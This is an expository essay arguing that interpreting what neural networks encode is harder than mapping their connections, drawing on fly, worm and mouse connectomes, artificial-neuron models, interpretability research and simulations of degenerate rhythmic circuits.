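# Why it is harder to interpret what neural networks encode than to map their connections

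## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

A neural network is a collection of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections. In an animal, the units are cells called neurons, and the network is all or part of the nervous system. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, the units are small calculations loosely modelled on neurons. Researchers can ask how the units in either kind of network connect. They can also ask what the signals represent and how the network recognises a face or recalls a name. Many neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers think the second kind of question is harder, and that a complete answer to the first would not settle it.

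The issue became practical once complete maps existed. About forty years ago, biologists finished the first connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every junction between neurons, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Maps of the fruit fly's far larger nervous system have followed. In *Connectomes*, a review of the fly maps, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) call such data necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* cites the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung for the view that a full connectome would reveal how the brain "makes us who we are". It rejects that view, pointing out that biologists have long had a map of the worm's 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections. Artificial networks need no separate mapping because their connections are numbers in a file, yet the complaint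 that nobody understands the trained network is just as common.

### Neurons, synapses and activity

A neuron at rest keeps a voltage across its membrane, with the inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it climbs to a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up to about +40 millivolts before it falls back. This brief reversal is an action potential, or spike, and it travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre. OpenStax's textbook chapter *How Neurons Communicate* explains that spikes are all-or-nothing, meaning that an input sets off a complete spike if it reaches the threshold and none otherwise.

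A synapse is the junction between one neuron and the next. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses raise the receiving cell's voltage, bringing it closer to firing, while inhibitory synapses lower it. One excitatory input is sometimes enough to make the cell fire, but often several must arrive at about the same time, and inhibitory inputs can cancel them. The cell in effect adds up its inputs at the point where its axon begins. At an electrical synapse, current passes directly from one cell to the other through connecting channels, almost without delay and in some cases in both directions.

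Activity means the moment-to-moment firing or voltage of neurons. It changes within milliseconds, whereas a synapse may last for months. What neuroscientists call physiology falls between the two and covers how excitable a given neuron is, how strongly a single synapse acts, and how quickly the cell responds.

### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron is a formula. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a function f:

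y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without f, a network of a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A popular choice for f returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the inputs are swapped, the total is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the output is 0.

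A weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse in a living neuron, and is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The bias corresponds loosely to the threshold. The output y corresponds to firing, although it is usually a graded number rather than an all-or-nothing spike. In most artificial networks, the neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's activations, or activity, are the values its neurons take for a particular input. Its parameters are its weights and biases, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them.

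### What learning changes

In a brain, learning alters the connections themselves. According to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, existing synapses grow stronger or weaker, new ones form, and old ones disappear. The best-known account of when a synapse strengthens is psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the synapse between two neurons grows stronger if the two are repeatedly active together. *Computational analysis of learning in young and ageing brains* discusses this rule alongside Bliss and Lømo's later discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength after intense stimulation.

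Experience changes how readily neurons fire, as well as the synapses between them. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly activated a group of neurons in the visual cortex of mice with light or current. Afterwards the cells had a lower firing threshold and fired more readily. The synapses between them had changed comparatively little in strength, and no detectable connections had formed between previously unconnected pairs. Maps of the connections drawn before and after the experiment could therefore look much the same.

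Learning in an artificial network is narrower, because it usually changes only the weights and leaves the wiring as it was. The programmer decides in advance which neurons feed which, usually starts the weights at random values, and supplies examples. For each batch of examples, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is repeated many times, and the weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result consists of millions of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of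 attempts to explain such networks, write that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

### Three questions about a network

One can ask three questions about a neural network: which neurons connect to which, what activity results, and what that activity represents. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the next, and much loose talk about "reading" a brain or a model comes from this mistake.

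The fruit fly neuron LT52 illustrates the difference between knowing a cell's connections, what it responds to, and what it is for. Researchers first identified LT52 in the connectome, and Kyllmann and Keesey describe the work that followed. The map shows that LT52 receives strong input from LC10, a visual cell type that responds to moving objects, and is three synapses away from sensors in the foreleg. Its outputs are positioned to inhibit LC10 and the steering cells that LC10 drives. Finding out what LT52 responds to required recording from a living fly with electrodes or microscopes. The recordings showed that it responds robustly to the fly's own movement signals and more weakly to oblong shapes in view. Its proposed function is to suppress the fly's reflex to steer towards its own leg while grooming. The wiring suggested this function and the recordings are consistent with it, but it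 is still a hypothesis, and testing it directly would require switching the cell on or off and watching the fly's behavior.

The same division holds in artificial networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read, and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Olah argues that a weight, likewise, makes sense only to someone who already understands the two activations it links. One of his examples of an understood activation is a neuron that detects cars in the image network InceptionV1. Listing the weights leading into that neuron answers the first question, giving its value for a particular photograph answers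 the second, and saying that it detects cars answers the third.

The third relation is usually called encoding. On a common working definition, activity encodes something when it carries information about that thing in a form that the rest of the network uses. An outside observer decodes something by recovering it from the activity, and may succeed even when the network does not use the information.

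Interpretation involves more than labeling neurons. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) divide it into a semantic part (what a network represents) and an algorithmic part (what operations it carries out on those representations). They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of an information-processing system, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and the physical or software medium that implements them. Davies and Khakzar call it trivial to answer that the representations are the activation values and the algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output. They are right, because that answer only renames the data to be explained.

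### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case for the claim can take the following form.

1. Connections can be measured by a definite procedure whose result can be checked.
2. Connections alone do not fix activity.
3. Activity alone does not settle what it encodes.
4. Even with the connections, the activity and complete freedom to intervene, a short and true account of how the network works is hard to find.

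Therefore, interpreting a network is harder than mapping it.

The first premise, about mapping, requires only that there be a fact about whether a synapse joins two cells, and an accepted way of finding it out. This can hold even when mapping is expensive. To map a brain, researchers slice preserved tissue into very thin sections, photograph them, trace each neuron from section to section and correct the errors, which is enormously expensive for large brains.

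The second premise depends on what "connections" includes. Liu (2026) explains in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a brain's connectome fixes the graph and the synapse counts, but leaves open how excitable each type of cell is, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast cells integrate their input and how fast learning runs. An artificial network's weight file includes the strength of every connection, so the network's activity can be calculated from that file, the function f and an input. For artificial networks, then, the premise applies only to the bare wiring diagram, or to the weights without any input. The premise's "do not fix" is also a weaker claim than "do not limit". *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) examines which computations a given wiring rules out whatever the response properties of its neurons, and a defender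 of the premise can accept that there are some.

Premise 3 concerns a complete recording on its own. Such a recording would list which neurons fired and when, or every activation value for every input. In Olah's comparison with computer memory, someone with its full contents must still work out how to divide them into variables and what each variable represents.

The fourth premise gives the investigator full access to the network and the freedom to intervene, which means silencing any neuron, or setting it to any value, and running the network again. This is routine in an artificial network but cannot be done in a whole brain. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that although they had every weight and could compute every activation, neither they nor anyone they knew could say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. The premise includes the word "short"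 because the full list of weights is a true account but not a helpful one. Their example of a short account is for noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody has found anything comparable for the board game Go. How short an account must be remains a matter of judgement. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) does not guarantee that every trained network has a satisfying description, but considers it reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

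The premises differ in how much they matter for artificial networks and for brains. Someone who accepts the second and third may still think that having both the map and the recordings would be enough. The fourth premise is that it would not be. For artificial networks, where the data are complete, the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. For brains, that premise is hard to test at all, because no one has yet had both a complete map and complete recordings.

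### Four senses of "harder"

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Someone could accept all four premises and still point out that mapping a mouse brain would cost far more than interpreting a small artificial network. "Harder" might mean at least four things, and each calls for a different remedy.

The claim might mean that interpretation needs more data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in neuroscience, where mapping ever larger brains is becoming feasible but recordings from single cells will cover only part of those brains for the foreseeable future. It reports that no method has yet captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at the resolution of single spikes. Better instruments would ease this difficulty, which hardly arises in an artificial network because a program can save every activation.

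A second possibility is that the data do not determine the answer. If two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind will not decide between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study by Méloux and colleagues of small networks trained on simple logical functions. They searched exhaustively and found many circuits (parts of the network that suffice for the task) that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several interpretations for each circuit. The paper also reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In such cases, a new kind of experiment or stricter criteria for an explanation would help.

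Even when the data determine the answer, finding it may take too much computation. A network of only 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ subsets, more than a thousand trillion, and any of them might be the circuit responsible for some behaviour. Clever methods need not try them all, but the work they require might still grow too fast as networks get larger. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, can address whether any method avoids this. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) applies it to the search for circuits.

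The last sense of "harder" is that interpretation may have no agreed test of success. People who disagree about a synapse can go back to the same images, but it is much less clear what they should go back to when they disagree about what a neuron represents. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) noted that we lacked both a meaningful understanding of artificial networks and a suitable benchmark for one. A decade later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still found no accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four common families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and concludes that none of them currently meets all three standards. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework but still list evaluation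 as an open problem. The lack of an agreed test also complicates the other senses of "harder", because until people agree on what counts as a correct interpretation, nobody can say how much data or computation would be enough to reach one.

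## How connections are measured in brains and in artificial networks

The first premise of the argument is that connections can be measured by a definite procedure whose results other people can check. For brains the usual procedure is volume electron microscopy, in which researchers photograph a block of tissue, layer by layer, at a resolution of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They need that resolution because neurons have very fine branches, typically about 200 nanometres thick in a fruit fly, according to *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* (2022). An ordinary light microscope starts to blur neighbouring objects together at about that size.

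### From tissue to a list of synapses

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, filmed the activity of neurons in a living mouse's brain, then mapped roughly a cubic millimetre of that brain. They fixed the brain, treating it chemically to preserve its structure after death. In this kind of work, heavy metals then darken the cell membranes and resin makes the tissue firm enough to cut. An automated knife cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine, because losing several slices in a row would interrupt every thin fibre that crossed the gap. Five automated electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images.

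Software stitched the photographs into whole slices and aligned each slice with its neighbours, correcting as far as possible for cracks and folds. To trace the cells, an artificial neural network then estimated whether neighbouring points in the volume lay inside the same cell, and another program used those estimates to join the points into cells. Separate software detected synapses and identified the sending and receiving cells.

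That software found 524 million synapses. To test it, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand in 70 small blocks. Compared with those marks, 96 percent of the synapses the software reported were real (its precision), and it found 89 percent of the real ones (its recall). If those rates hold across the whole volume, the map contains about 21 million false synapses and lacks about 62 million real ones.

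Tracing errors can do more damage than errors about single synapses. If the software cuts an axon in two, every synapse beyond the cut disappears from that cell's record. If it fuses two cells, each acquires the other's connections. Proofreaders therefore inspect the traced shapes and split or join them, with some help from correction software. By September 2024 the mouse map had received more than a million such edits. One axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. The team had separated about 84,000 neurons from one another by then, but only 1,433 had proofread axons.

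The uncorrected map can be badly wrong. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a program that finds and repairs some of the errors in the mouse data. Before the repairs, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons appeared to share four or more synapses. About 97 percent of those pairs appeared only because cells had been wrongly fused in the map.

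Other methods differ in the early steps. For the male fruit fly, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) used an ion beam to shave the surface of the tissue and photographed each newly exposed face. This gives the same 8-nanometre resolution in all three directions, which makes it easier to follow thin fly neurons from one layer to the next. The work took seven machines 13 months.

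Some laboratories now trace connections with conventional light microscopes. To get around the blurring, they can soak the tissue in a gel that swells and moves small structures far enough apart to see. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel discussion, Andrew Payne of the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio said that light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can record several colours, which lets researchers label particular proteins in the same tissue. His group had just reported reading 24 proteins in one sample along with the shapes of its neurons. Electron microscopes produce greyscale images that don't directly identify proteins in this way. Information about proteins could supply some of the physiology that a connectome lacks.

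### The maps so far

Researchers traced the cells of the worm *C. elegans* by hand, finishing in 1986. Progress was slow until automated tracing became good enough for larger animals. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) covered a large part of the fruit fly's brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped the whole brain of one female in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), using images taken by Davi Bock's laboratory. There were 21 million of these images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Berg and colleagues released a map of the male fly as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in *Cell* in September 2026. It adds the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a path from a sense organ through the brain to the neurons that move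 a leg.

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 10,000 |
| Adult fly, part of the central brain | 2020 | about 25,000 | about 20 million between these neurons |
| Fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million between these neurons; about 130 million detected |
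| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 84,000 separated | 524 million detected |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million detected |

People often call the fly maps "complete", meaning that they cover all the neurons, though not every synapse. In the female brain, software detected about 130 million synapses, but fewer than half have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the receiving sites are on tiny twigs, many of which proofreaders have not reattached to their cells. In the male, Berg and colleagues report that 40.1 percent of synaptic connections join two proofread neurons. The proportion of missing synapses varies between brain regions, so the maps may not preserve the relative strengths of connections, as they would if the missing synapses were a random sample.

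### What the finished map contains

A connectome is essentially a table in which each row is a sending neuron, each column is a receiving neuron, and each entry is the number of synapses from the first to the second. The female fly's table has about 19 billion entries, nearly all zero. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which leaves about 2.7 million connections. The largest has more than 2,400 synapses. The underlying data also include the position of every synapse. This matters because some large fly neurons have compartments that work partly independently, so a single row may be too coarse to describe them.

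The five-synapse rule is meant to remove false connections. A stray error might produce one synapse between two cells that never touch, but five independent errors between the same two cells are unlikely. In unproofread data, however, errors are not independent. A single wrong fusion can create many false synapses at once, as happened with the pairs in the mouse, so the rule depends on good proofreading. The fly proofreading seems to have been thorough. When the team proofread 826 neurons again, the existing versions scored 99.2 percent for agreement by volume with the corrected ones.

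The synapse count differs from an artificial network's weight, partly because it has no sign. To tell excitation from inhibition, the fly team used software that predicts from the images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. They combined the predictions for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses and assigned the cell a single transmitter, although some fly neurons release more than one. They then treated acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. The predictions appear to be generally accurate, but any one of them may be wrong.

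The strength of a connection is also an estimate. Connections with more synapses tend to be stronger, other things being equal, but two synapses can differ in size and in how much transmitter they release. Researchers have not settled how finely synapses need to be measured. One speaker on the Brain Inspired panel suggested that recording whether a synapse is large or small may be enough, but added that work on the hippocampus, a region important for memory, points to a need for much finer measurements.

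The table leaves out some signals. The female fly's map omits electrical synapses because the images are not sharp enough to identify them, although the worm's map includes them. No list of synapses includes the hormones and other chemicals that reach neurons by diffusing through the tissue. Because the tissue is dead, the map shows the connections at only one moment and does not directly record which were growing or shrinking.

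These omissions affect what one can infer from a connectome, which is the subject of the second premise. The first premise still mostly holds if it covers only the presence and number of synapses, because the signs and strengths of connections in a brain map are based partly on assumptions.

### Measurement error and real differences

Each map of a fly's brain comes from one individual, but maps of different flies broadly agree. Where the map of the female brain overlaps with the partial map of 2020, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely match. Berg and colleagues compared the male map with the female maps and found 7,205 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 114 that differ in form, 262 found only in males and 69 found only in females. The principal neurons of the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for learning about smells, vary much more from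 one fly to the next.

However, some of the apparent variation comes from the mapping itself. A speaker on a Brain Inspired panel on whether a brain map could reveal a memory called the data "extremely noisy" and distinguished technical noise from biological variability. The obvious way to separate the two is to map the same animal more than once.

In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) compared nine versions of the fly's compass circuit, a group of some 400 neurons that tracks the direction the fly is heading. Four versions came from four different flies. The other five came from the same flies with one step of the processing changed, such as the proofreading or the software that detects synapses. These choices changed even a simple count. For the same 433 neurons in one fly, the number of connections with at least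 three synapses was 16,741, 18,452 or 23,340, depending on the detector and the filter.

To put all the differences on one scale, they used the fact that many of these neurons have a position around the compass, so that a connection from one to another spans an angle. For each pathway p, meaning all the connections from one family of cells to another, they calculated the share of the connection strength that falls into each of eight 45-degree bins. Call this profile m_p. The distance between maps a and b is then

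d(a, b) = Σ w_p · ½ ‖m_p(a) − m_p(b)‖ / Σ w_p

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences across the eight bins, and w_p is the share of the receiving cells' input that the pathway provides. Identical profiles give 0 and profiles with no overlap give 1. If there were only one pathway, and a tenth of its strength moved from one bin to another, the distance would be 0.1.

On this scale the four flies were between 0.108 and 0.212 apart. Changing only the synapse detector moved a single fly's map by 0.084 or 0.090, depending on the filter, which is 78 to 83 percent of the distance between the two most similar flies. On three other measures the detector's effect ranged from 56 to 115 percent of the smallest difference between flies. Proofreading between two releases of one fly's map moved it by 0.104, nearly the distance between the two most similar flies, though on another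 measure the change was only 15 percent of the smallest difference between flies. Two releases of the male fly's map were zero distance apart because its compass circuit had been finished before the earlier release.

The result is limited because the detector comparison used one fly and one of the two detectors was an older design. The distances between flies also include differences in processing, since only one pair of flies was mapped with methods from the same family. The purely biological differences may therefore be smaller than the figures suggest, which would make the maps less reliable for comparing flies. For now, researchers cannot attribute a difference between two flies' connectomes to the flies themselves unless they know how much reprocessing changes the map of a single fly.

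I don't think this refutes the premise, because researchers found the error through the kind of check that the premise requires. But it does limit the premise. The procedure yields a connectome with a margin of error that researchers can estimate, and for some circuits that error is large compared with what they hope to study.

### The cost of a whole mouse brain

Another objection is that mapping a brain seems too slow and expensive to be called the easier task. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that proofreading the map of the female fly's brain took about 33 person-years, and the male's map took an estimated 44. A mouse brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so at the same rate per neuron it would need more than 30,000 person-years of proofreading.

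The real figure could be much higher, because mouse axons are long. If each of 100 million neurons needed 100 edits, the low end of the range in the cortex, and a proofreader made 500 edits a week, the work would take about 400,000 person-years. At an assumed $50,000 per person-year, proofreading alone would cost roughly $1.7 billion by the earlier estimate and $20 billion by this one. Imaging would add to the cost. A mouse brain has a volume of around 500 cubic millimetres, so at the rate of the 2025 project, imaging it would take a single microscope about 1,250 years and produce about 1,000 petabytes of data.

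Mapping methods are improving, which these calculations don't take into account. Correction software made more than 164,000 of the edits to the mouse map. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* names the mouse, and eventually humans, as future targets.

Mapping connections is expensive, as the objection says, but the estimates above were possible because the task divides into units. Researchers can count the slices left to photograph and the axons left to correct, and calculate what a faster microscope would save. In the mouse block, proofreaders had worked on the axons of about 1.7 percent of the separated neurons. Nobody can give a similar percentage for how much of those neurons' function is understood, because there is no agreed list of things to find out.

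### Reading an artificial network's weights

Reading the connections of an artificial network costs almost nothing, even though training it may have been very expensive. The connections between a layer of 1,000 neurons and the next layer of 1,000 form a table of a million numbers, much like a connectome's table, except that each entry is a signed strength. One line of code can print any entry. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 14,000 times less than the images of the mouse block.

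Researchers also don't need to estimate precision or recall for an artificial network's connections. Two researchers can confirm that they have the same network by comparing checksums of their weight files. A checksum is the result of a short calculation on the whole file, and it almost certainly changes if a single digit does. The file also stays accurate over time, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, which is a serious obstacle for outside researchers, but the companies' own staff have all the weights.

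Differences between individual artificial networks are equally easy to measure. Two networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights will end up with different weights, and subtracting one set from the other gives the exact difference. Differences between two brain maps, by contrast, can also come from detection errors or incomplete proofreading.

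## Why the same connections can produce different activity

The second premise of the argument is that even an error-free brain map would not determine what the neurons do, because activity also depends on things that a connectome leaves out. Two connected units are enough to show how this can happen.

### Two units that inhibit each other

Call the activities of the units x₁ and x₂, measured from a resting level, so that a negative number means less active than at rest. Each unit inhibits the other:

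dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(−g x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + tanh(−g x₁)

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a unit's activity changes. The first term on the right pulls the activity back towards rest. The second term is the effect of the other unit, passed through the function tanh, which is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 and −1. The gain g sets how strongly each unit responds to the other.

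While both activities are small, tanh(−gx) is roughly −gx. Subtracting the second equation from the first then gives

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt ≈ (g − 1)(x₁ − x₂)

so the difference between the units shrinks if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. At g = 0.5, all activity dies away, wherever the pair starts. At g = 2, a small lead for either unit grows until tanh levels off, and the pair settles near (0.96, −0.96) or (−0.96, 0.96), depending on which unit was ahead. It stays there after the input that gave one unit its lead has ended, so the pair holds one bit of information.

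At both gains, a connectome would contain the same two neurons with an inhibitory synapse in each direction, whether or not the pair could store a bit. The gain might represent the strength of the synapses, which a synapse count roughly estimates, or how steeply the neurons respond to input, which the count does not measure. In an artificial network, g would be one of the weights in the file. But even someone who knew that g was 2 could not tell which of the two states the pair was in without knowing where it started. The same is true of larger artificial networks with loops in their wiring.

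Leeches have real pairs of this kind, which help time the heartbeat. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, simulated such a pair with more realistic equations. They tried every combination of the values they chose for eight conductances, which measure how much current a cell's channels and synapses can pass. The 10,321,920 resulting pairs fell into ten groups. Some pairs were silent, some spiked, and in some the two cells behaved differently from each other.

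### Many settings, one rhythm

A small circuit that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters is a standard case for studying how wiring relates to activity. In its pyloric rhythm, three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts of spikes in turn. The usual model has three cells that inhibit one another through seven synapses.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the properties of cells and synapses must be set to produce this rhythm. They took five versions of the PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the living neurons in isolation. They combined these in every possible way with 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths and simulated all 20,250,000 circuits. They then checked each circuit against fifteen criteria drawn from recordings of real animals. About 2 percent of the circuits,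 more than 400,000, met all fifteen.

Every circuit had the same wiring diagram, so the failures directly support the second premise. The successes illustrate degeneracy, which means that different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) notes that the synaptic conductances varied about a hundredfold. A researcher therefore can't infer the synaptic strengths from a normal rhythm. Filling in missing values with averages from several animals isn't safe either, because averaging the parameters of two working circuits may produce one that doesn't work.

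Two degenerate circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions may respond differently when something disturbs them. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* makes this one of the conditions for calling circuits degenerate.

A simpler model of the pyloric circuit, which uses the same family of equations as the two-unit example, gives a similar spread. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a small set of circuits had the same firing order, but seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of their allowed values.

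These results come from simulations. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues asked whether animals really build their circuits with such varied parameters. If development keeps the parameters similar in every animal, measurements from a few animals could supply the values missing from the others' connectomes. That would greatly reduce the number of measurements needed, but someone would still have to make them.

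Better estimates of synaptic strength might help less than expected. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests on 100 degenerate models of the pyloric circuit, in which the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels. So for this circuit, a connectome lacks even rough estimates of some of the parameters that matter most.

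### Switching a fixed circuit between rhythms

The missing parameters also change within a single animal. Chemicals called neuromodulators alter how readily neurons fire and how strongly synapses act, so the same circuit can switch from one rhythm to another within moments, far faster than new synapses could grow.

*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) treats this switching as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Its simulated network sets the gait of a four-legged animal. The network has one motor neuron for each leg and two pairs of neurons that inhibit the motor neurons, one pair for galloping and one for trotting. A controller switches between the gaits without changing the connections. To produce a gallop, it keeps the gallop pair firing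 in bursts and shifts the trot pair to steady firing. The bursts set the timing of the motor neurons, so the two front legs move together and so do the two hind legs. When the trot pair bursts instead, diagonally opposite legs move together.

Degeneracy makes this harder, because the same dose of a neuromodulator can have different effects on two neurons that normally behave alike. Each simulated neuron has seven types of channel. If ḡ is the list of their maximum conductances, three numbers summarise it:

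(g_f, g_s, g_u) = S · ḡ

S is a table of sensitivities, and the three results describe how the cell's currents amplify or oppose a change in voltage on fast, slow and very slow timescales. Together they predict whether the neuron will burst, fire steadily or stay silent. Three equations in seven unknowns generally have many solutions, which helps explain why neurons with quite different channels can behave the same way. The controller adjusts some of the channels until the three results reach their targets, so the neurons don't have to start out alike. It reliably switched 200 simulated networks from gallop to trot, even though their conductances varied by up to a factor of five.

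The wiring still mattered, because the simulations produced no stable gait when each gait had one controlling neuron instead of a pair. In this model, neuromodulation can switch the network between rhythms only if the wiring allows them. The simulations can't show whether real animals change gait this way.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The worm *C. elegans* allows a more direct test, because biologists have its connectome and can record from most of the neurons in its head at once. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons become active when light hits them and glow more brightly when calcium rises inside them, a sign of activity. They held each worm still, aimed the light at a single neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs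 of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. For many other pairs, the evidence was too weak to decide either way.

Synapse counts alone would predict these responses poorly, because a signal may pass through several neurons on its way. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene activity which connections were excitatory, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections, improved the match, but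 it was still poor.

Part of the discrepancy came from signals that do not cross synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, short proteins that can drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it, but they responded strongly. In mutant worms with a defect in neuropeptide release, they responded weakly or not at all. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

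A search across the head found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in worms without the mutation but not in the mutants. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. These pairs communicated about as fast as the rest, although biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow background signals. Neuropeptides can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with glutamate, but neuropeptides make its overall effect on AIY excitatory.

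Biologists can also map these signals, at least in outline. The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* describes a neuropeptide connectome of the worm, which other researchers compiled from gene activity and from data on which neuropeptides bind to which receptors. On average, a neuron has more links in this map than in the synaptic one. But a neuropeptide and a matching receptor only make a signal possible, so researchers need recordings to find out which links the worm uses.

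The stimulation experiment used engineered worms that crawled at no more than about a fifth of the normal speed, and their signalling may be abnormal too. If the simulation's assumptions about timing were wrong, that would explain some of the poor fit. But some mismatches don't depend on the simulation. In a large fraction of the pairs joined by a synapse, stimulating the first neuron had no detectable effect on the second.

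Responses also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign. Learning may be one reason. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a one-minute trial, so a map averaged over many trials can't explain how its behaviour changes from one moment to the next.

### Groups in the wiring and groups in the responses

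Researchers who have a connectome but no such recordings often look for function in its large-scale layout, assuming that neurons wired together as a group also work together. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* by sorting the worm's 188 head neurons into groups twice, once by their synapses and once by their responses in the stimulation data. The same algorithm found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the responses. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, the match was 0.105. When they made the algorithm find equal numbers of groups in both networks, the match fell almost to zero.

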